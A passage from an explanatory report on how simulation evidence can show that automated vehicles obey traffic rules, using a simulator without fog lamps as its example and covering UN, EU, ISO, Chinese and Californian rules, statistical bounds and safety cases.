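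Coverage figures reveal a missing fog light only if they include the car's behaviour. Suppose a developer runs all 200 of its planned scenarios, with visibility from 20 to 200 metres, in a simulator without fog lights. The coverage of foggy conditions is 100%, but the coverage of the behaviour "turns on its fog lights in fog" is zero, because no run could show the lights coming on. A developer who reported only the first figure would appear to have tested fog thoroughly. An annex to R185 mentions both ways of measuring coverage. Foretellix takes this to mean that developers must use both, but the wording it quotes is only that coverage "can be measured" in both ways.

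Under R185, a developer can't skip fog tests by excluding fog from the operational design domain (ODD). The evidence must cover conditions at and beyond the ODD's boundaries, and the chosen scenarios must include some that require the automated driving system to start a fallback response, such as stopping safely.

A lamp missing from the simulator need not prevent approval. Assessors look at "the combined coverage of the testing results from all pillars", meaning virtual, track and real-world tests, so a developer can fill a gap in one with evidence from another. For the fog-light rule, simulated drives could test the commands to the lamps, and a film of a real car could show the lamps responding. The developer has to document which test covers which part of the rule so that the assessor can tell whether the gap is filled.

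The table shows what a developer could submit for the fog-light rule. The entries are examples and don't come from either UN text.

| Evidence | What the developer could submit | Would it expose a missing fog light? |
|---|---|---|
| Limitations of the simulation tools | "The simulated car has no fog lights, so these drives show commands only" | Yes, if someone has audited the lamps |
| Numerical error estimates | The visibility measured at each fog setting, with its likely error | No, because a missing lamp has no error to measure |
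| Comparison with a real car | Lamp states, speeds and stopping distances from matching drives | Yes, if the comparison includes the lamps |
| Coverage of conditions | The number of scenarios at each level of visibility | No |
| Coverage of behaviour | The number of foggy drives in which a lamp could come on, and did | Yes |

### How an assessor can check the evidence

An assessor can also run confirmatory tests, which check the manufacturer's own results. A European Commission proposal for the guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would let assessors use simulation for these tests, but they would be expected to stay within the tools' scope and capability.

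That limit is sensible, but it makes the developer's description of the simulator very important. If the description lists the fog light as missing, the assessor knows to check the light on a real car. If it wrongly lists the light as working, the assessor may run a foggy drive in the simulator and see a pass based only on a copied command.

SAE, an engineering standards body, also proposed a safeguard that would let assessors request more scenarios and test evidence if they find the manufacturer's scenarios insufficient (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, 2026). For the fog-light rule, one useful request would be a foggy drive with the ADS disconnected, to check whether the simulator turns the lamps on by itself.

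R185 may not always specify what an assessor should check. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a paper that Britain submitted in September 2026 identified requirements in R185 with no specific provision for assessing them. Britain asked whether to align, simplify or remove the section on assessment. A UN working group is to review both regulations and has until January 2029 to propose amendments. Its possible tasks include further work on credibility and testing, so the conditions for simulation may change within two years of R185 taking effect.

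Responsibility for the missing lamp could also be affected by a proposal from Britain and its Vehicle Certification Agency. They have suggested ways to approve an ADS separately from the car, so that a supplier could sell the same system to several car makers. The supplier would presumably be responsible for sending the fog-light command, and the car maker for the lamp. Both companies' tests could then miss a fault in the connection between the two. The British paper acknowledges that requirements may be difficult to split and that legal responsibility may be unclear, and it proposes validating the system in vehicles.

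Regulators may also add lamps that no current simulator has. In October 2026, Japan proposed requirements for a marker lamp to show other road users that an ADS is driving. The lamp would stay lit except when the turn signal on the same side is operating. If countries adopt such a lamp, testers will have to add another switch to the simulated car and deal with another pair of lamps that can interfere with each other.

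### The ISO method for qualifying simulators

R185 requires simulation tools to be credible but allows different ways of demonstrating it. ISO/PAS 34506:2026 offers a shared method. It is a publicly available specification, which needs less agreement than a full international standard. Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick and Benoit Anctil of Transport Canada, the Canadian transport ministry, led its development.

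According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, the method qualifies a virtual test environment at three levels: how it performs, how its makers developed it, and how testers use it. The article doesn't give the criteria for each level, so the following account of how they would apply to a missing fog light is partly guesswork.

Checking the simulator's performance would probably mean comparing it with real measurements, which would reveal the missing lamp only if someone thought to measure lamps. Checking how the simulator was developed might reveal the gap if its specification listed every lamp and its makers had tested each one.

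The third level looks the most promising because it concerns what testers do with the simulator. A simulator without fog lights may be suitable for testing speed limits but not Article 58. A tester who had to justify each use would need to compare the rule's variables with the simulator's features, using the same worksheet that identifies untestable rules. If the simulator were qualified only for "traffic-law testing" in general, the missing feature could go unnoticed.

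Highways News reports that qualifying a simulator with the ISO method can support the evidence in an application for approval under R185 but doesn't replace the regulation's own requirements. An authority could accept the qualification and still ask for proof that the lamps work.

Khastgir argues that greater confidence in simulation could make safety validation more efficient. Daniel Quirke of Wayve, a developer of self-driving systems that contributed to the standard, considers a single internationally recognised standard essential for trust in virtual evidence. Both helped to produce the standard, but their argument has merit. If ten developers describe their simulators in the same format, an authority can compare them and notice that one has left out the lamps much more easily than if each developer chose its own format.

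A common method could also lead all ten developers to qualify simulators with the same gap if they don't think to check lamps. Quirke hopes the standard will develop to cover the latest simulation methods, and neural simulators would be an obvious candidate.

*Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) compares five approaches to assessing credibility, including the EU's, and finds that all of them assess simulation models individually. None has a settled way of judging several connected models. This is a serious weakness for testing lamp rules, because a command can get lost in the bridge between the ADS and the simulated car even when both work.

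The paper appeared in June, several months before the ISO method. The new method qualifies a whole test environment, which may address part of the criticism. For lamps, it would do so only if the assessment followed a command all the way from the ADS to the trace.

### The EU regulation and the risk left for public roads

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) contains the EU's rules for fully automated vehicles. Applicants for approval should use the consolidated version of 24 March 2026 instead of the original text. The regulation includes requirements on the credibility of virtual tools, and the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, has published technical guidance on how to assess them. Driver-assistance systems, which leave a human responsible for the car, come under Regulation No. 171, for which the United Nations has a separate annex on credibility.

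According to *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough*, the EU's credibility requirements concern the team's experience, proof and traceable documentation. The paper calls the regulation a useful baseline but "general and qualitative". An experienced team with excellent records could meet such requirements while using a simulator without fog lights. The records would help an investigator later find out what went wrong, but they wouldn't necessarily prompt anyone to check for missing fog lights before approval.

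The EU's physical tests could also reveal a fog-light fault that simulation missed. Under the regulation, the European Commission's test programme assigns lane changes and collision avoidance to a test track, and the car's response to national traffic rules to real roads. Road tests use real lamps, so the simulator's lack of fog lights doesn't matter, but they can expose a fog-light fault only if there is fog. If one day in 50 is foggy, and the days are independent, ten days of road tests have about an 18% chance of including any fog. An authority that wants evidence about fog lights has to arrange artificial fog, wait for suitable weather, or accept separate tests of the lamps and the software.

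In *A Laboratory on the Road*, Eriksson (2026) argues that the EU's approval process never fully resolves the uncertainties and risks of automated driving. Authorities can't fully inspect or verify in a laboratory how such a system will behave in traffic. Eriksson finds that the regulation therefore limits where and when the system may drive, uses scenarios to test the car's overall behaviour instead of the workings of particular components, and relies more on road tests and monitoring after sale. As a result, the boundary between testing and deployment disappears, and members of the public become subjects in a continuing experiment.

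Testing only the overall behaviour is a particularly weak check of the fog-light rule, because a drive can show that the lamps stayed off but not whether the ADS, the wiring or the bulb was at fault.

Eriksson's criticism is more convincing for some parts of the rule than for others. A developer can check whether a fog light responds to a command without driving on a public road, so if an approved car had no working command for its fog lights, the cause would be a careless assessment, not unavoidable uncertainty. Fog recognition is harder to check because tests in artificial fog can miss rare failures. Some risk of these failures will remain when the car goes on sale, however well the developer has assessed the simulator.

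R185 also relies on monitoring after sale, so the same objection applies to it, at least in part. The FIA, the international motoring federation, views the UN rules more favourably, but its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) also treats them as the beginning of an evolving framework, not as "the definitive validation of this technology".

Eriksson and the supporters of the ISO method don't directly contradict each other. A common method should improve the evidence an authority sees before approval, while Eriksson is concerned with what remains unknown afterwards. The practical difficulty is to avoid leaving more unknown than necessary. When a developer leaves a question for monitoring, an authority could reasonably ask why a cheaper test before sale wouldn't answer it.

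### China's more detailed approach

Since Article 58 is Chinese law, China's standards matter most for the fog-light rule. 51WORLD, which sells simulation software, reports in *智驾L2/L3强标实施倒计时！SimOne构建高可信准入验证体系* (2026) that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued the mandatory standard for driver assistance on 27 June 2026, and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The company also reports that the ministry released the approval draft of the standard for automated driving, with a proposed start date of 1 July 2027.

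The automated-driving standard is more relevant to Article 58 because an ADS has to turn on the fog lights itself. With driver assistance, a human still drives and can turn them on.

China specifies what to check in more detail than the UN texts do. Its representative told a UN working party in January that the national regulation was based on the draft of GTR 26, with additional and more detailed provisions. China has also presented a method for testing whether an ADS obeys traffic rules, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Innovation and Application of Testing Methodology on Traffic Rule Compliance*. The method applies the same rules to an ADS as to a human driver and has 398 evaluation criteria across 12 core driving tasks. Testers combine simulation, closed test sites and real roads.

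A long list of criteria is more likely to expose a missing lamp than a general duty to obey traffic law is. If one of the 398 criteria covers fog lights, the tester has to enter a result for it. A simulator without fog lights can't supply that result, so the tester must either record the criterion as undetermined or test it on a real car. The tester may instead enter a forced failure or a copied command, which would hide the problem in the completed form.

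Commercial tools for meeting the Chinese standards don't necessarily prevent this. 51WORLD's simulator, SimOne 3.9, comes with 890 scenarios for the automated-driving standard and 136 for driver assistance. Users check the simulated camera by comparing its images of a checkerboard with a real camera's and measuring how far the corners are out of place. They check the vehicle model by comparing its speed, acceleration and rate of turn with recordings from a real car.

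These checks are useful, and their numerical results would suit an authority that wants error estimates. But a simulated car with no lamps could pass both, because neither checkerboard corners nor acceleration depends on lamps. SimOne's library includes extreme weather and other vehicles with their high beams on. These help test how an ADS reacts to glare, but they don't show whether the ego vehicle has fog lights that the ADS can switch on. A developer preparing evidence on Article 58 would need to expand the credibility assessment to check whether the ego vehicle's lamps can be switched on and off.

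## Stating what the results support

A test report can be accurate and still omit what the simulator couldn't test. Suppose a car passes all 24 rules that Sun and colleagues judged testable in LawBreaker. Its developer could truthfully write "The car passed every testable rule" or "The car passed 24 of 60 relevant rules, and we did not test the other 36". Few readers of the first statement would guess that the developer had not tested 60% of the relevant rules.

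Passing "every testable rule" also gets easier as the simulator gets worse. If a simulator could test only one rule, the car would have to pass only that one. Giving the total of 60 prevents this, because a missing feature reduces the 24 but not the 60.

On the stricter count, without the fog-light rule and the horn clause, the figures are 22 rules passed and 38 not tested.

### One line for each rule

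Totals don't tell readers which rules are missing. A developer can show this by giving each rule one of four verdicts (passed, failed, undetermined or outside the ODD) with the evidence for it. Here are five lines from such a report, with invented figures, for a car that drives only on city streets:

| Rule | Verdict | Runs that could show a pass or fail | Evidence | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
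| Red lights (Article 38) | Passed | 210 | No violations in traces that record the light, the speed and the stop line | Nothing |
| Lane changes (Article 44) | Failed | 140 | Three violations, all of which recurred in reruns | A fix, then all 140 runs again |
| Fog lights and hazard flashers (part of Article 58) | Undetermined | 0 | The ADS sent both commands in all 12 foggy runs, but the simulated car has neither set of lamps | A film of the real lamps responding |
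| Railway crossings (Article 43) | Undetermined | 0 | The map has no crossing | A new map or a track test |
| Expressway speeds (Article 78) | Outside the ODD | 0 | The ADS refused all 20 routes that used an expressway | Nothing, unless the ODD changes |

The third column keeps vacuous passes out of the results, so a rule with only vacuous passes stays undetermined. Marking a rule "Outside the ODD" also requires evidence that the car stays out of the excluded conditions.

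The counts in the summary at the top should always add up to the total number of rules. Under LawBreaker's counts, the summary for a city car would list 24 rules as passed, 24 as undetermined and 12 as outside the ODD, or 22, 26 and 12 on the stricter count.

The report must also identify the exact set-up, since a new bridge or car model can change which lamps work. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026), which compares how vision systems respond to real images and simulated copies, advises evaluators to keep the identifiers of the system and the images for every comparison so that others can reproduce any disagreement. *WM-Cov* (2026), which covers neural simulators, warns that a decision to stop testing rests on weak evidence if nobody can tell which prompt, random seed, route and planner produced each trace. For lamp rules, the developer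 should also record the date and results of the on/off audit.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the car completes 300 independent runs without breaking a rule. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. At a failure rate of 1%, that chance is about 5%. A car with a higher failure rate would therefore have failed at least once in more than 95% of such tests, and the tester can give 1% as the 95% upper bound. For *n* clean runs, the bound is

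p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Now suppose that only 12 of the 300 runs had fog. The other 288 provide no evidence about fog lights, so for the fog rule *n* is 12 and the bound is 22%. (The shortcut of 3/*n* gives 25% here, because it is less accurate for small numbers.)

| Runs that could show a failure | Failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 1% |
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 12 | 0 | 22% |
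| 0 | – | None |

The 1% bound applies to all drives and the 22% bound to foggy drives, so the two are consistent. Fog occurred in 4% of the runs, so a car that left its fog lights off in a quarter of foggy drives would break the rule in 1% of all drives. The tester needs 299 clean runs in fog to reach a bound of 1% for foggy drives. That would take about 7,500 runs if fog occurred at the same rate, or 299 if the tester set fog in every run.

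If the simulated car has no fog lights, no run can show whether the ADS would have obeyed the rule. *n* is then 0, and a clean record is certain whether the ADS would always use fog lights or never use them. The runs therefore put no bound on the failure rate.

The 12 foggy runs can still support a claim about whether the ADS sends the lamp commands. If it sent both in every run, the upper bound on its rate of failing to send them is 22%.

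These figures assume that the runs are independent. If the 300 runs were 30 scenarios repeated ten times each, in a simulator that gives almost the same result every time, the bound would be close to 9.5%. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey of research on differences between simulated and real driving, points out that assessors also can't treat results as independent evidence when the tests share a modelling error. For instance, if a tool always copies the lamp's state from the command, all 300 runs contain the same mistake.

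For a bound from simulation to apply to real traffic, the simulated drives must also resemble the car's real ones, in the right proportions and with every feature that affects the result. LawBreaker deliberately searches for scenarios in which Apollo breaks the law, so its drives don't meet this condition, and Sun and colleagues don't claim that they do. The share of its test cases that fail is therefore not an estimate of how often Apollo would fail on a road.

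*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* recommends that assessors separate evidence that a set of tests can find failures from evidence that supports an estimate of risk. A developer can have plenty of evidence that the tests find failures without having any that supports a risk estimate. The survey also notes that repeated success doesn't establish anything about conditions the tests left out.

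For the fog rule, an accurate statement might read:

> The ADS sent the commands for fog lights and hazard flashers in all 12 simulated drives in fog. If these drives are independent and resemble the foggy drives the car will make, we can be 95% confident that it fails to send them in no more than 22% of such drives. The simulated car has no fog lights or hazard flashers, so the drives did not test whether the real lamps would come on.

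### Recording the gap in a safety case

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, calls for a safety case. Rules that the California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted in April also call for one, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines the driving task to include steering, braking, and making the car conspicuous through lighting, signalling and the horn. A safety case based only on steering and braking would therefore leave out part of the task.

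The rules are less helpful for revealing that a simulator lacks a feature. Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a manufacturer that considers a core element of the safety case not applicable must justify leaving it out. But the elements are broad, such as the operational design domain or the testing process, so a manufacturer could cover all of them and describe its testing at length without mentioning that the simulator has no fog lights.

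Article 3.8 also lets a manufacturer use road tests or simulation to support its updated safety case when it wants to change the terms of its permit. Most manufacturers must also drive at least 25,000 test miles on public roads throughout the intended ODD, so simulation alone isn't enough for the change as a whole. But this driving tests the lamps only if someone records whether they came on.

A developer can record the missing fog light as an assumption, which the developer treats as true in the argument, or as an open item, which is a question someone still has to answer. An assumption such as "the real fog lights come on when the ADS commands them" needs a reason and a way to find out if it is wrong. If nobody has tried the real lamps, the missing simulated lamp should be an open item. Once a tester has filmed the real lamps responding to the ADS on one car, the developer can close the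 item and record a narrower assumption, that other cars of the same model have the same wiring.

*Defeater Cards* (2026) provides a form for such doubts. A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim in a safety case, or the evidence for it. Each card has an identifier, a date and a status, and is organised around six questions. For the missing fog lights, it could read:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
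| What is in doubt? | The claim that the car obeys Article 58 in fog. The on/off audit found no fog lights on the simulated car. |
| Why does it matter? | The claim assumes that the real lamps obey the ADS. If they don't, other drivers may see the car too late. |
| Who reviewed it? | A simulation engineer and a lighting engineer |
| When does it arise? | On every drive in fog |
| Where does it apply? | The lamps, their wiring and the software that controls them |
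| How will the developer deal with it? | Film the real lamps responding to the ADS. Until then, the car does not drive in fog. A bulb may still fail later. |

The last entry includes a restriction because, without one, the car could go on sale with the item still open. If the car isn't allowed to drive in fog until someone tests the lamps, the developer has a reason to test them.

A missing fog lamp in the simulator is enough to block the claim that simulation shows compliance with Article 58, but a working one doesn't show that the car is safe in fog. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* recommends similar limits for its own check, which measures whether a vision system relies on the same parts of a real image and its simulated copy. A good result removes only one kind of doubt, although a bad one can block the use of simulation evidence. The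 researchers tested 96 pairs of images from three scenes and explicitly make no claim about other sensors, planning or overall safety.

### What developers say about simulated miles

Developers' public statements tend to give totals. In February, Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis in American cities, introduced a neural simulator based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. It wrote that its ADS had driven nearly 200 million miles on real roads without a human driver and "billions of miles in virtual worlds". The simulator generates both camera and lidar data, and engineers can request fog in plain language.

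In the announcement, Waymo mentions one difficulty with the simulator. Longer scenes take more computing power and are harder to keep stable, and Waymo presents a more efficient version as the solution. Waymo doesn't list there any features of the car or the road that the simulator leaves out, or say whether the simulated car has working lamps.

This isn't evidence that Waymo fails to test its lamps, because a product announcement is not a safety case and Waymo may use another vehicle model or a real car for such tests. But an outsider can't judge compliance with a lamp rule from billions of miles without knowing how many of them required the lamp and whether it worked.

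Waymo's earlier papers describe its methods in more detail. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) states that the company checks compliance with road rules through scenarios, on real roads and in simulation, and that together these cover even rules that rarely come up. The approach is sensible, but a reader would need a list of the rules and the evidence for each to check the claim about coverage.

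In *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), Waymo scores each simulated scenario on collisions and serious injuries. A car that left its fog lights off would score the same as one that used them, unless the lights changed whether or how badly it crashed. The measure suits a test of collision avoidance, but a good score doesn't show that the car followed traffic law.

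Claims about real-world driving can be just as hard to judge. Tesla told European regulators that cars using Full Self-Driving, which is a driver-assistance system and not an ADS, travel more than seven times farther between crashes than the average American driver. Stan (2026) reports in *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* that researchers told Reuters the figure depended on unrealistic assumptions about which cars the Teslas would replace.

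The Dutch regulator approved the system and said it had relied on its own tests instead of Tesla's figures. But Kirkham and Mannes (2026) report in *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret* that the regulator won't publish how it evaluated the system because it considers the details Tesla's commercial secrets. The tests may have been thorough, but outsiders can't tell which traffic rules they covered.

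Some secrecy is reasonable, since detailed test results could help competitors. A list of rules with a verdict for each would give away much less and still tell safety researchers what was tested and how. For example, an entry might read "fog lights: undetermined in simulation, passed on a real car".

### Whether lamp rules matter beside collisions

A developer might object that fog lights don't justify this much work. Running a red light can kill someone, whereas driving with the fog lights off usually causes no incident. Testing time is also limited, so a month spent on fog lights leaves a month less for testing junctions.

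This is right as an argument about which tests to do first, and in some conditions a lamp makes almost no difference. Suppose the car has stopped on a city street where visibility is 100 metres. A driver approaching at 30 km/h, with a one-second reaction time and braking at 6 m/s², needs about 14 metres to stop and can see even an unlit car from much farther away.

On a faster road in thicker fog, a rear fog light could prevent a crash. At 80 km/h, the same driver needs about 63 metres to stop. If visibility is 50 metres, the driver will see an unlit car too late, but will have room to stop if the car's rear fog light is visible from 80 metres. The 80 metres is an invented figure, and the calculation does not estimate how many crashes fog lights prevent.

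Simulated crash counts can't show whether a car's lamps affect safety unless other road users in the simulation respond to them. LGSVL's background vehicles don't avoid collisions when they follow set waypoints, so crash counts from those simulations aren't evidence that lamps don't matter.

#### The Cruise car without headlights

In San Francisco in 2022, three police officers stopped a car belonging to Cruise, a driverless taxi company, that was driving at night with its headlights off (Automotive News Europe, *Autonomous vehicle with no human driver pulled over by U.S. police*, 2022). One officer tried the door and walked back to the patrol car. The Cruise car then drove through the junction and stopped again in the next block (BusinessLIVE, *US police pull over driverless Cruise car, leaving everyone confused*, 2022). Cruise said the car had moved to the nearest safe place.

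Police spoke to the car's remote operator, a maintenance team came to collect it, and the officers issued no ticket. FOX6's *Driverless car pulled over by San Francisco police* reports that Cruise blamed human error for the headlights being off and said it had fixed the problem. The driverless taxi service ran only between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m., so its cars needed headlights on every trip.

The case supports both sides of the argument. The reports mention no crash, which fits the view that lamps matter less than collisions. A human driver would probably notice unlit headlights because the road ahead would be dark, but a car with lidar, which supplies its own light, may drive much as usual, so its driving might not reveal the fault. The fault still endangers people who rely on seeing the car, such as a pedestrian about to cross.

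It is also doubtful that simulating the driving software would have found the problem. Neither report explains the human error, but if someone had set up the real car wrongly, a simulated car with perfect headlights would still have passed the tests. Checking the lamps before each shift would have been more useful.

#### How California now cites driverless cars

Since 1 July 2026, police in California who see a driverless car appear to violate traffic law have been able to issue its manufacturer a Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance. KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* says the new rules end a long-standing exemption for driverless cars. Although news reports call the notice a ticket, the regulation's section on notices sets no fine.

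The California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) gives a manufacturer 72 hours to pass an officer's notice of noncompliance to the department, or 24 hours if the officer saw a possible danger to others. A manufacturer that misses the deadline may lose its permit. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the department investigates each notice and can restrict, suspend or revoke the permit if the manufacturer can't fix the problem.

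The department's announcement describes the notices as for moving violations, but the regulation covers any alleged violation of the state's Vehicle Code, which requires headlights in darkness. So an officer who stopped the Cruise car today could probably issue a notice. The department could then ask for sensor data, video and the commands the ADS sent. A developer that already logs lamp commands and the lamps' reported states could answer quickly.

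A fleet can accumulate many parking violations without collisions. Cities could already issue parking tickets to driverless cars, and Waymo received 4,178 in San Francisco in 2025, up from 589 the year before, according to *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026). The most common reason was stopping in a space meant for another kind of vehicle, such as a tour bus. These violations are mostly a nuisance rather than a danger, but a developer with thousands of them couldn't claim that its cars obey traffic law.

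Regulators may also act before anyone is hurt. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars repeatedly entered active construction zones. In one incident, three cars drove into a closed section of Highway 101. Waymo said the incidents near that site caused no collisions or injuries (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The ban still rested on safety, because the regulator's definition of an imminent hazard requires a substantial likelihood of severe injury. A single unlit fog light would be unlikely to meet that test, though a fleet driving at night without headlights might.

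The objection therefore justifies testing lamps later or less thoroughly when they have little effect on risk, but not leaving them out of the report. For a slow city shuttle, the developer could enter "undetermined; low risk at speeds up to 30 km/h" beside the fog-light rule and move on to testing junctions. If the developer doesn't want to test the lamps, it can claim that the car avoids collisions in the tested conditions without claiming that it obeys traffic law.
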